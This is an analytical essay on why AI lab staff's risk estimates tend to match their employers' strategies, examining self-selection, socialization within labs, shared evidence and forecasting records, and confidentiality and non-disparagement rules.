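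This kind of selection can mislead an organization even if the hiring pool as a whole is well informed. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes an action that has a 10% chance of destroying the world, where people's estimates of that chance vary at random. If a company hires only people whose estimates are low enough to make the action acceptable, its whole staff will sincerely but wrongly support it. A nonprofit that hires only people with high estimates will have a staff who sincerely overestimate the risk.

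Someone who knew the intake rates could undo the distortion by dividing the number of staff in each group by that group's rate. For the lab, this gives 480/0.8, 120/0.4 and 5/0.05, which recovers the original 600, 300 and 100. But each of the five most worried employees stands for twenty candidates. If the lab had by chance taken in three or seven of them, the estimate for the pool would have been 13% or 17% instead of 15%. And if a lab had taken in none of the most worried group, nobody could tell from its staff that the group existed.

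### The split between OpenAI and Anthropic

Sorting can also happen all at once, when a group leaves to found a new organization. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The project became Anthropic. The split presumably left each company with a narrower range of views than OpenAI had before. Anthropic's staff wrote its strategy themselves, so it could match their beliefs from the start.

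It's less clear what the two groups disagreed about. In the announcement, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed their common goal of safe AI, but people usually say such things when parting on good terms. Matuschak's notes quote a *Financial Times* report from the following May, in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to differences over the group's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Amodei has since said that he left over differences in vision, according to NDTV.

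None of these accounts mentions a disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. Both groups planned to keep building powerful models, and both said they wanted to do it safely. The split is therefore good evidence that people sort themselves by their views on how to run an AI company, but weak evidence that they sort themselves by how likely they think catastrophe is, since no one is known to have asked either group for estimates at the time.

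### People who join without a view

People can only self-select by their views on AI risk if they have such views, and many recruits may have no firm opinion. They join for the pay, the colleagues or the interesting work. leogao argues that for most people a job is just a job, and that the average Amazon employee probably has no strong opinions on the future of delivery drones. He adds that OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year he has been there, and that hiring only people who share the company's outlook would have been much harder. Recruits from Google and Amazon bring their old employers' cultures with them and tend to cluster.

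Another commenter in the same discussion replied that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI. The commenter said that people with strong views on safety had left or stopped applying, so the indifference of those who remained could be a result of filtering.

A more general reply is that an employer can sort people by their views on risk without anyone thinking about risk, if it sorts them on a correlated trait such as enthusiasm for new technology. Suppose the correlation between enthusiasm and risk estimates is −0.3, which is fairly weak, and a lab's recruits are on average one standard deviation more enthusiastic than the pool. If the relationship is linear, their risk estimates will average 0.3 standard deviations lower. In the pool from the worked example, measured in log-odds, that lowers the typical estimate from about 10% to about 8%. An employer whose recruits were one standard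 deviation less enthusiastic than the pool would have a typical estimate of about 14%.

Weak sorting is enough to produce a gap, but not one as large as the gap between MIRI and everyone else in 2021. A gap that large probably requires people to choose an employer partly because of their views on risk, which is much more plausible for a campaigning nonprofit than for a company with thousands of engineers.

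The reply also limits what selection can explain. If a recruit arrives with only a temperament and forms her opinion on the job, selection explains why the lab's view appealed to her, but something that happened after she joined explains why she holds it. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the majority's opinion shapes what people at a company consider a reasonable view. Attrition would strengthen this effect, since each worried person who leaves increases the majority's share of the staff.

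### What self-selection predicts

If self-selection were the whole explanation, employees would hold their employer's view on their first day and would hold it no more firmly five years later. A researcher who moved from a nonprofit to a lab would keep the same estimate of risk. A team's average could still change as people joined and left, as in the invented safety team whose average fell from 39% to 20%. Testing whether individuals' views drift therefore requires following the same people over time, including those who leave.

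This matters especially when a lab is growing fast. Suppose a lab's staff put the risk at 20% on average, and the lab changes its strategy and then hires people whose estimates average 8%. If it doubles in size every year and nobody leaves, the average falls to 14% after one year and 11% after two. An outsider might think the staff had come around to the new strategy, even though the original employees' views had not changed.

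Hiring can't change the mix of views at a lab within a few weeks, though, and it can't change what any one person says. Self-selection doesn't explain why staff who defended one strategy in the spring defend its opposite in the summer, except perhaps if the lab had hired people who tend to agree with their leaders. It also doesn't explain why some employees' views move away from their employer's. The worried insiders whom Mills described, for example, had presumably trusted their companies more when they joined.

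## Socialization inside frontier AI labs

Some researchers join a frontier lab with no settled opinion about catastrophic risk from AI and hold a firm one two years later. Socialization explains the change if it came from the people and routines around them rather than from new evidence about AI.

The usual definitions of socialization are broader than this. *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* (Capitano, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) uses John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein's definition, in which socialization is how people pick up the social knowledge and skills that a role demands. A newcomer can learn whom to ask for computing time and which arguments her colleagues find boring without changing her mind. The textbook chapter *9.3 Socializing* also includes attitudes in its definition. For views on AI risk, the relevant question is whether the job changes what she privately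 believes about the danger.

### How employers shape newcomers

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977; final version 1979) provides the standard scheme. It describes six choices that every employer makes about newcomers, deliberately or not.

| Choice | One option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Train recruits as a group | Train each one separately |
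| Formal or informal | Keep recruits apart while they learn | Let them learn on the job |
| Sequential or random | Set an order of steps | Leave the order open |
| Fixed or variable | Set a timetable for full membership | Leave the timing open |
| Serial or disjunctive | Provide an experienced guide | Provide none |
| Investiture or divestiture | Affirm who the newcomer already is | Strip that identity away |

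In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates whose employers had put them through a planned, common programme identified more with the organization, were less inclined to leave, and made fewer attempts to change how their job was done. But the graduates reported both the training and its results, and those who liked their employer may have remembered their training more favourably. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a summary of this research, warns that nobody has yet shown that the tactics cause the outcomes. Loyal employees also don't necessarily share their employer's beliefs, as someone can be devoted to a bank without accepting its forecast of interest rates.

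Some employers don't want to remake their recruits. AcaWiki's *Doing new things in old ways* summarizes a 1983 paper in which Van Maanen argued that many organizations, perhaps most, choose people for their distinct talents. This seems likely at a lab that offers one researcher $100 million. But the lab may want the researcher's own ideas about training models and still expect agreement on why the company should exist.

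Some of the influence comes before researchers join a lab, a process sociologists call anticipatory socialization. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that about half of a friend's AI doctoral cohort at Berkeley had decided to graduate early for lab jobs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get one. By the time they start work, these students may have spent years on the questions that labs consider important. Researchers who first measured the students' beliefs on their first day at a lab would attribute all of this influence to self-selection.

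### Talking like an insider

Newcomers have to learn a lab's vocabulary to follow its meetings, and some of the terms imply beliefs about how AI will develop. According to The Information, many researchers think that the first lab whose AI can develop its own successor will achieve "takeoff", after which rivals would struggle to catch up. Anyone who plans work around takeoff is treating a contested forecast as fact, at least while planning.

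A researcher who repeats her lab's views on risk may not believe them. People adopt a group's way of speaking to be understood, and this compliance should fade when she talks to old friends or changes jobs, while a changed belief should persist. Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence of belief than words. When Sun's interviewer suggested that much of the dark talk in AI circles was posturing, Sun partly agreed, saying that most people who joke about a coming "permanent underclass" don't literally believe in one. But Sun had met many young workers who sought lab jobs because they feared ending up in it.

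Daily work influences researchers' views more than shared vocabulary does, because it makes them act on the lab's view of risk. Someone who writes safety reports before each release has to treat the danger as something that tests can measure. Even if she doubts this, she must write the report, and she will spend far more time making the tests work than considering whether any test could measure the danger.

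### March's model of mutual learning

Agreement can make an organization less accurate even when each person who conforms is acting sensibly. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, showed this by simulating an organization of 50 people who face 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. The right answers don't depend on what anyone thinks. People start with random beliefs (yes, no or no opinion), and the organization has a "code" of official answers, equivalent to a house view, which starts out blank.

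Two things happen in every period:

1. People learn from the code. Wherever the code has an answer that differs from a person's own, the person switches to it with probability *p*₁.
2. The code learns from people, but only from those who have more right answers than it does. If most of them reject the code's answer to a question, the code keeps it with probability (1 − *p*₂)*ᵏ*, where *k* is the number who reject it minus the number who don't. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the old answer survives one time in eight.

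This goes on until everyone agrees with the code about everything, and then nothing changes, even though some of the shared answers may be wrong. Faster socialization (a higher *p*₁) brings agreement sooner but leaves the organization with fewer right answers, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. March got the best results when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to adopt it.

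For one person, the first step is easy to calculate. If the code's position stays fixed and nobody relapses, a newcomer who disagrees with it on some point still disagrees after *t* months with probability

(1 − *p*₁)*ᵗ*

If *p*₁ is 0.1 a month, each disagreement has a 28% chance of lasting a year, so a newcomer who arrives with ten would keep about three. If *p*₁ is 0.3, the chance falls to about 1%, and the newcomer would probably keep none. Both rates are invented, because nobody has measured *p*₁ at an AI lab.

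Growth slows the convergence. Suppose a lab doubles in size every year, as leogao says OpenAI roughly has, and that nobody leaves and every recruit starts out disagreeing on the point. More than a third of the staff would disagree at any given time if *p*₁ is 0.1, and about 15% if it is 0.3. A young, fast-growing lab can therefore have many dissenters even if almost everyone eventually comes to agree.

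In March's model, a newcomer has good reason to adopt the beliefs in the organization's code, since they are usually closer to the truth than the average person's. But this leaves everyone worse off later. March found that a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate. During the learning process, the slow learners supplied most of the improvement, but the fast learners had more accurate beliefs, so nobody gained personally from being slow.

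In March's model, an organization updates its shared beliefs only from people who are right more often than those beliefs are, so it must be able to identify these people. That is doubtful for AI risk. A lab soon finds out whose training method works, but it has no such record for predictions about superhuman AI, so its house view may instead follow whoever is senior or eloquent. Slow socialization would then preserve disagreement without making the house view more accurate.

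The model also covers a changing world, which is closer to the situation in AI. With fixed membership, the code's accuracy first rises and then falls to chance, because everyone has agreed on answers that go out of date. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevents this decline. The recruits know less than the people they replace, but some of them are right where the code is wrong. March warned that the benefit shrinks if recruits' beliefs already resemble the code, so a lab that screens applicants for commitment to its mission may lose some of that benefit.

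### Reported culture at three labs

Anthropic's culture is the best documented of the three, largely because its chief executive talks about it. Dario Amodei spends a third of his time, "maybe 40%", on the culture, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics, in what staff call a Dario Vision Quest. In *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*, former employees say he gives the work a sense of historic purpose, which strengthens their loyalty.

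These meetings convey the belief that powerful AI is coming soon and that Anthropic is developing it for the right reasons. But the meetings take up only about 1% of a working year. If working at Anthropic changes people's beliefs a lot, colleagues and daily tasks probably contribute more to that change than the speeches do.

Receptionists at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters hand visitors a pocket-sized copy of Amodei's optimistic essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, according to Meyer's *Mission as Management*. Amodei also thinks aloud on Slack and trusts staff to keep what he writes confidential, as Albergotti (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*. Being trusted with confidences may make staff feel more like members of a group, though they may also simply learn something from the posts. Employees rely heavily on Claude, Anthropic's model, when making decisions.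 Anthropic trained Claude on a written statement of the company's principles, so its answers may repeat some of the company's views to employees, but there is no evidence on whether this affects their opinions about risk.

Another belief is that if the lab did not lead, a less careful company would. Someone who often talked to Anthropic's founders in the early days said that opposition to OpenAI's Sam Altman was an "incredibly productive rallying cry". The Decoder, drawing on Keach Hagey's reporting, says that Anthropic staff see their company as a "healthier alternative" to OpenAI. A newcomer who accepts this comparison has a reason to want Anthropic at the frontier, however large or small she thinks the risk is.

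Roose (2023) spent several weeks at Anthropic for *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* and found its staff anxious. In a passage that Willison quotes, he described dread as "a dominant theme" and compared himself to a food writer meeting kitchen staff who wanted to talk only about food poisoning. But co-founder Ben Mann told him he was "not too concerned".

Roose's account fits poorly with the assumption that working at a lab makes people worry less. Ruth, the hypothetical researcher, lowered her risk estimate from 30% to 10% after joining, but a colleague who arrived from an advertising firm with an estimate of 3% might raise it to 10% in the same two years. Their average in log-odds would stay at about 10%, so a survey that compared averages would miss the change, which would appear only as a narrower spread of answers. The 2021 survey shows little sign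 of such narrowing outside MIRI, where secrecy and close social ties may have had their own effect.

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* gives the fullest account of socialization at OpenAI. Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former executives and employees, according to a review in The Nation (2025). She told Big Think that Altman often tells staff they work at an unusual company, and that he seeks to align them through a "quasi-religious sense of purpose". The book describes two retreats at which Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, burned a wooden figure. Practices like these suggest to staff that their work is momentous, a belief compatible with almost any estimate of the risk.

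Hao first visited OpenAI in 2019, for three days. In The Guardian's *The OpenAI empire*, she recalls that people there called the company transparent and collaborative, but she found it very secretive. Staff may have sincerely believed their flattering description or just been repeating it to a visitor, and three days isn't long enough to tell. Hao is also a critic of the company, and people with complaints may have been more eager to talk to her.

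There is much less evidence on Google DeepMind. Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of its co-founder Demis Hassabis, says that in about 2010 DeepMind's founders insisted superintelligence was possible, refused to commercialize their work and almost ran out of money. They put research before products and believed general AI could be built, which most investors then thought absurd. This account covers the founders' beliefs before Google bought the company, but not how the thousands of people who joined later formed their views of the danger.

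### If careful people don't build it

Sun interviewed researchers across the labs off the record, for about an hour each. She told 80,000 Hours that many of them expect mass job losses and that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone is "not an uncommon belief". When Qureshi, who interviewed her in June 2026, asked how they could keep building AI, she said the most common answer was that the benefits would be worth the danger. Another was "If I don't do it, they're going to do it", and researchers usually added that a careful person could make the result safer.

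This second argument, which also draws some worried people into lab jobs, makes it coherent for a frightened employee to stay. An employee who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if her careful lab stays in the race and 45% if it leaves has a reason to stay. She can therefore adopt her employer's view of what to do without lowering her estimate of the risk. If socialization works mainly this way, it would help explain why the surveys find only small differences in risk estimates between employers.

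The argument fails if the lab's presence speeds up its rivals enough to outweigh the benefit of its careful practices. If those practices remove five points of risk but the extra competition adds eight, the total rises from 45% to 48%, and the world would be better off without the lab. Nobody inside the lab can observe what would have happened without it, so researchers there are likely to rely heavily on their colleagues' opinions.

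Wide acceptance of the argument doesn't prove that labs instil it, because it may be correct. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, a New Republic article critical of the companies, says that a firm that stopped would lose its staff to competitors while China carried on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, used similar reasoning when the company weakened its safety commitments in early 2026, saying that unilateral promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

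But this is only an argument against stopping unilaterally. Someone who stays only because rivals would continue should welcome an agreement that binds every lab, and a researcher who opposes such an agreement must have some other reason for building AI. Amodei's call for industry-wide pacing is at least consistent with the argument.

### Disagreement inside the labs

If socialization were very strong, staff would rarely contradict their employer in public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and compared it with another lab where he had worked. Two safety researchers still at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, echoed his account on X, and Benton called it "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026).

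Employees also argue with Amodei. *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* quotes a person close to him as saying that he answers them on Slack "in good faith as a peer". Some staff joke that he has "Sama Derangement Syndrome", after Altman's online handle, so the hostility to OpenAI isn't universal. In March's terms, the code learns from individuals when such an argument changes the chief executive's mind. If he usually wins, the same openness socializes employees very effectively.

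Teams within one company can have different cultures. Before he left OpenAI, Amodei ran its safety team, which kept much of its code and many of its Slack channels private. In 2019 the team's fears about GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained, delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. A former OpenAI leader said the team "felt like a priesthood". Its members had the same employer as colleagues who were eager to sell products, so a researcher's views may have depended more on her team than on her employer.

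Some socialization also happens outside any one company. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found the field more split than expected, with many ideas existing only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices. Researchers from rival labs may eat together, and views learned from a community rather than an employer would not differ much by employer.

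### Exposure and effect

Reporters can establish that the Vision Quests take place, since several people describe them and Amodei confirms them. It is much harder to establish how far the meetings change anyone's beliefs, because reporters who visit after employees have joined don't know what those employees thought before. Anthropic says it tries to hire people it trusts, so employees who agree at the meetings may have already agreed on their first day. Reporters are also more likely to write about a burning effigy than about an engineer who skipped the retreat, because the effigy is more unusual.

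A study that followed newcomers from their first day, as the psychologist Jennifer Chatman did with the values of new accountants, could still mistake the effects of shared evidence for socialization. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's researchers worried that the Claude 4 models might help people make biological weapons, so the company built filters to catch dangerous conversations. The filters were expensive and often blocked harmless conversations. When the finance team complained, chief executive Dario Amodei kept the filters. An engineer who watched this might well have come to trust the company more in response to the evidence of how it had acted.

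## Shared evidence: agreement without bias

An engineer who trusts Anthropic more after watching it keep an expensive safety filter has learned something true about the company. If her colleagues saw this too, they may all come to agree with the company's strategy without pressure or wishful thinking. Shared evidence could in principle fully explain why researchers' views on risk tend to match their employers' strategies.

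Lab staff have evidence that others lack, because they use models before release, read internal test results and hear about failures early. Outside forecasters, for example, have extrapolated from public benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) to estimate how long a task AI can complete. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, data that OpenAI and Google later released about their own use of AI showed much shorter tasks, and at OpenAI the length grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. An employee who was calmer than outsiders about the pace of progress may simply have been better informed.

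Nonprofit staff may instead have the advantage of time. Someone who has spent ten years studying whether an AI system could hide its aims during training may see a flaw in a safety plan that a busy engineer would miss.

A single result could be enough to change Ruth's mind. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, is simplest in odds:

*odds after* = *odds before* × *P*(evidence | catastrophe) / *P*(evidence | no catastrophe)

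Ruth's original 30% chance of catastrophe is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose she reads an internal evaluation whose result is four times as likely in a world that avoids catastrophe as in one that doesn't. Her odds fall to 3 to 28, or just under 10%. An outsider who hasn't seen the evaluation should stay at 30%, and neither of them has made a mistake.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on "agreeing to disagree" seems to rule out this sort of disagreement once the two have talked. Suppose two people have the same prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any private evidence, and each updates correctly on what they learn. If their current estimates are also common knowledge, so that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal.

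Another person's estimate is itself evidence. If Ruth puts the risk at 10% and her friend Omar, who works at a nonprofit, puts it at 30%, he can infer from her estimate that she has seen something reassuring, and he should lower his own. If he lowers it only to 20%, she can infer that he has seen something worrying. They can keep exchanging estimates until they agree, without revealing any documents, so confidentiality alone doesn't excuse their disagreement.

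But Omar can make this inference only if he knows what Ruth might have seen and how she would have reacted to it. From her figure alone, he can't tell whether an evaluation lowered it from 30% to 10% or she already believed 10% as a student. He should change his own estimate a lot in the first case and perhaps not at all in the second. Organizations that keep their tests secret usually also keep secret which tests they ran, so outsiders have little basis for the inference.

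The other conditions are just as doubtful. Self-selection would give the staff of different organizations different priors. Omar may also suspect that a rule about what Ruth could say shaped her answer, in which case he can learn little from it about what she believes.

Researchers often don't know what their peers think. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, asked experts in AI research and policy to guess their own group's median answer to a question about timing. Their average guess was 32%, but the true median was 50%.

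The conditions are closer to being met inside a lab, where colleagues read the same documents and argue about their estimates. Even unbiased researchers would therefore agree more with their colleagues than with people elsewhere.

People who agree could still leave much of their evidence unused. Suppose two people each toss a coin in private and then estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, so they agree and Aumann's theorem holds, but if they showed each other the coins, they would know whether they match.

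### Facts, arguments and deference

Ruth's colleagues could have changed her mind in three ways that look alike from outside. They may have shown her a fact, such as a test result. They may have persuaded her with a sound argument that needs no secret information. Or she may have adopted one colleague's figure because she considers him the better judge.

If the lab published everything it knew, a decisive fact should change outsiders' minds as soon as they saw it. An argument can spread without that disclosure, because anyone can write it down, so disagreement that lasts for years after an argument is published needs some further explanation. MIRI has published its main arguments. If its staff agree because those arguments are sound, other researchers who study them with equal care should come to agree as well.

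If Ruth deferred to a colleague, publication would give outsiders nothing new to examine, since she could only point to him. Deferring can be reasonable, because nobody at a lab can check everything, and a colleague trained in virology probably does know more about biological weapons. It differs from socialization because she chose him for his judgement and would stop relying on him if his predictions kept failing. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these happened, and Ruth herself may not remember.

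### Ten readers of one memo

Suppose ten colleagues have read the memo describing Ruth's evaluation, and each now puts the risk at 10%. An outsider who treated their estimates as ten independent findings would divide the odds by four ten times and get a risk of about one in 2.4 million. The right estimate is still about 10%, because the lab ran only one test.

To see how much the ten readers gain by catching one another's mistakes, say that the memo's own error is typically 10 percentage points, and that each reader independently misjudges what it implies by another 10. The typical error of the average of *n* readers is then

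√(10² + 10²/*n*)

The typical error is about 14 points for one reader and 10.5 for ten, and it never falls below 10 however many people read the memo. Two people who had read different memos with unrelated errors would have a typical error of 10 points, slightly lower than that of the ten who shared one. If only two of the ten had read the memo and the other eight had deferred to them, the error would be about 12.

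The same arithmetic applies to a nonprofit whose staff have all worked through one set of arguments. They may have checked every step, but if they share a false premise, hiring more people who accept it won't correct the error.

### The argument from motive

People who doubt that shared evidence explains the agreement often reply that staff say whatever benefits them financially. In *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement discusses a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues of AI's likely effect on the economy. AI experts expected more growth than economists, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) or the public did. Klement attributes part of this to "talking your own book", investors' slang for praising what one owns. But the "AI experts" were 27 industry specialists and 25 policy experts, and the policy experts presumably had much less to gain.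 Klement treats them as one group, although comparing the two would have begun to test the idea.

Critics can find a motive for a high risk estimate from a lab as easily as for a low one. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. His post came a few weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion, and many people took it as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. But Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has given a similar range of 10% to 20%, so someone can reach such a figure without wanting to market Anthropic.

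Pointing to a motive becomes a real argument when it yields a testable prediction, stated in advance, that shouldn't hold for people without the motive. If warnings are marketing, lab staff should give higher estimates of risk in public than in anonymous surveys. Outside testers who own no shares but have examined the same models, and so have seen much of the same evidence, shouldn't show that difference. If staff play down the danger to protect sales, their public estimates should be lower than their anonymous ones.

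Some forecasters in effect made a prediction of this kind, and it failed. In a survey on AI progress in 2025, 421 people estimated the best score that AI would reach on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The median forecast was 62%, but the actual figure was 82%. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI's analysis of the survey, inferred from a few dozen written explanations that many forecasters expected labs to avoid reporting high scores because these would invite scrutiny. That is a small sample, and what a company publishes isn't the same as what its staff believe, so this is only a small point against the argument from motive.

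The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts allows a broader check on whether people in the industry talk up their technology. If they do, they should predict faster progress than economists or policy experts. In the panel's first three rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between expert groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. However, as in the larger surveys, most of the industry group worked outside the labs, with only 20 of the 76 at one of five leading AI companies.

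### Accuracy as a test

Forecasting records are a better test than motives of why lab staff agree. If they agree because they have better evidence, their forecasts should be more accurate than outsiders' on questions that have since been answered. There is no particular reason to expect this if they agree only because like-minded people applied to the labs.

The closest thing to a test so far compares subject experts with superforecasters. In 2022, 169 of them took part in a tournament about threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

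| AI result | Subject experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts were less wrong. All four results came out as they did largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

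*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that supports the same conclusion. Between 2021 and 2023, machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. By the second year, the researchers' probabilities had become more realistic, while the superforecasters' were still too low. People who work in a field may learn faster than outsiders when its progress surprises them.

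None of these comparisons scores lab staff separately, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes enough of them for a rough separate score, but its published results so far mostly show how quickly everyone's forecasts went out of date. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

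In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey ended. An Anthropic employee who had used Mythos would have had an advantage on this question, but would not necessarily have known more about AI's dangers.

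Lab leaders are the only insiders with much of a public forecasting record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Progress has since moved closer to the leaders' predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, informally scored 18 months of forecasts and judged that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress and superforecasters had underestimated it more. Todd estimates that what the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

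AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering, counting only one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions and counts any that come true late as misses, while Todd gives credit for being nearly right. Neither method can show whether the leaders had better evidence, because someone who always expects rapid progress will look well informed whenever progress is rapid.

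Public information was also enough for some outsiders to forecast well. The 421 people in the 2025 survey were mostly junior and came largely through social media and a newsletter. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They did much worse on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion. Any advantage lab staff have may be larger on questions like revenue, where the companies hold the best data.

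### From capabilities to catastrophe

Even if lab staff clearly forecast short-run questions more accurately than others, that would be little evidence about whether their estimates of catastrophe are right. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

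If we assume that a catastrophe would require very capable AI, an estimate of the risk has two parts:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(very capable AI) × *P*(catastrophe | very capable AI)

Benchmark forecasts test beliefs related to whether very capable AI will arrive, but much of the disagreement is probably about whether it would cause a catastrophe if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Suppose the sceptics had given very capable AI only a 10% chance of arriving by then (an invented figure), and later learned that it was certain to arrive. Their estimate would rise to 1.2%, still about a seventeenth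 of the concerned group's.

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much either. If one person puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, five years without a catastrophe favour the lower estimate by only about 1.05 to 1.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate records for each type of forecaster. To help assess catastrophic risk, these questions would have to cover failures of safety measures as well as test scores, and someone other than the labs would have to judge the answers. In the 2025 survey, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threat from medium to high, which it did. Another question, about persuasion, was never resolved because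 OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April.

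## Speech rules: what staff may say

Outsiders can learn from a lab employee's forecasts only if she is free to state them. Suppose Ruth, a lab employee, believes the risk is 30%. A speech rule changes the answer she gives but not her belief.

She can comply by refusing to give a figure, or by saying 10%. The economist Timur Kuran calls the lie *preference falsification*, which means stating a view one doesn't hold to avoid the consequences of stating the true one. In his account, people weigh the satisfaction of speaking honestly against how they expect to be treated for it, so Ruth might say 30% to her sister and 10% to a reporter on the same day. Contracts mostly produce silence instead, because the clauses that AI companies have used forbid criticism but don't require anyone to give a low number. If lab staff do misstate their views, the likelier cause is a less formal motive, such as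 the wish to keep a manager's trust.

### From contracts to good manners

Confidentiality agreements are the most binding rules, because courts can enforce them and they still apply after someone leaves the job. A researcher can say that AI is dangerous but cannot describe the failed test that convinced her, so outsiders hear her opinion without the best evidence for it. Non-disparagement clauses forbid even criticism based on public information. Under publication review, managers decide whether a finding can be published. Press approval rules require staff to get permission before giving an interview, which is one reason people who sign public letters often add that they do so in a personal capacity.

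The softest rule is the unwritten expectation that a trusted employee will phrase things safely. Staff decide for themselves what is safe to say. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* describes its author's frequent conversations with lab employees who want him to be well informed but don't want to betray their employer's trust. They tell him a fair amount that is neither widely known nor an important commercial secret, though a strict reading of their contracts might well forbid some of this.

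Informal rules may matter more than formal ones. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, commented on the 2024 online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* with a list of what holds back criticism of the labs. She put confidentiality first, then the labs' informal powers, which range from being less keen to collaborate with a critic to making life harder for the critic's colleagues, and then researchers' own wish to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. She had signed a non-disparagement clause herself, but said that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. Her wish to be known for keeping agreements, so that labs would trust her with confidential information, probably did.

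### OpenAI's exit agreements

Barnes's clause was part of an agreement that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign since at least 2017. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the contract, in which signers promised never to disparage the company and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises was liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer. According to a former employee from 2017, people employed after 2019 were also threatened with losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign.

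Daniel Kokotajlo refused when he left in April 2024. He later said the shares he was risking made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

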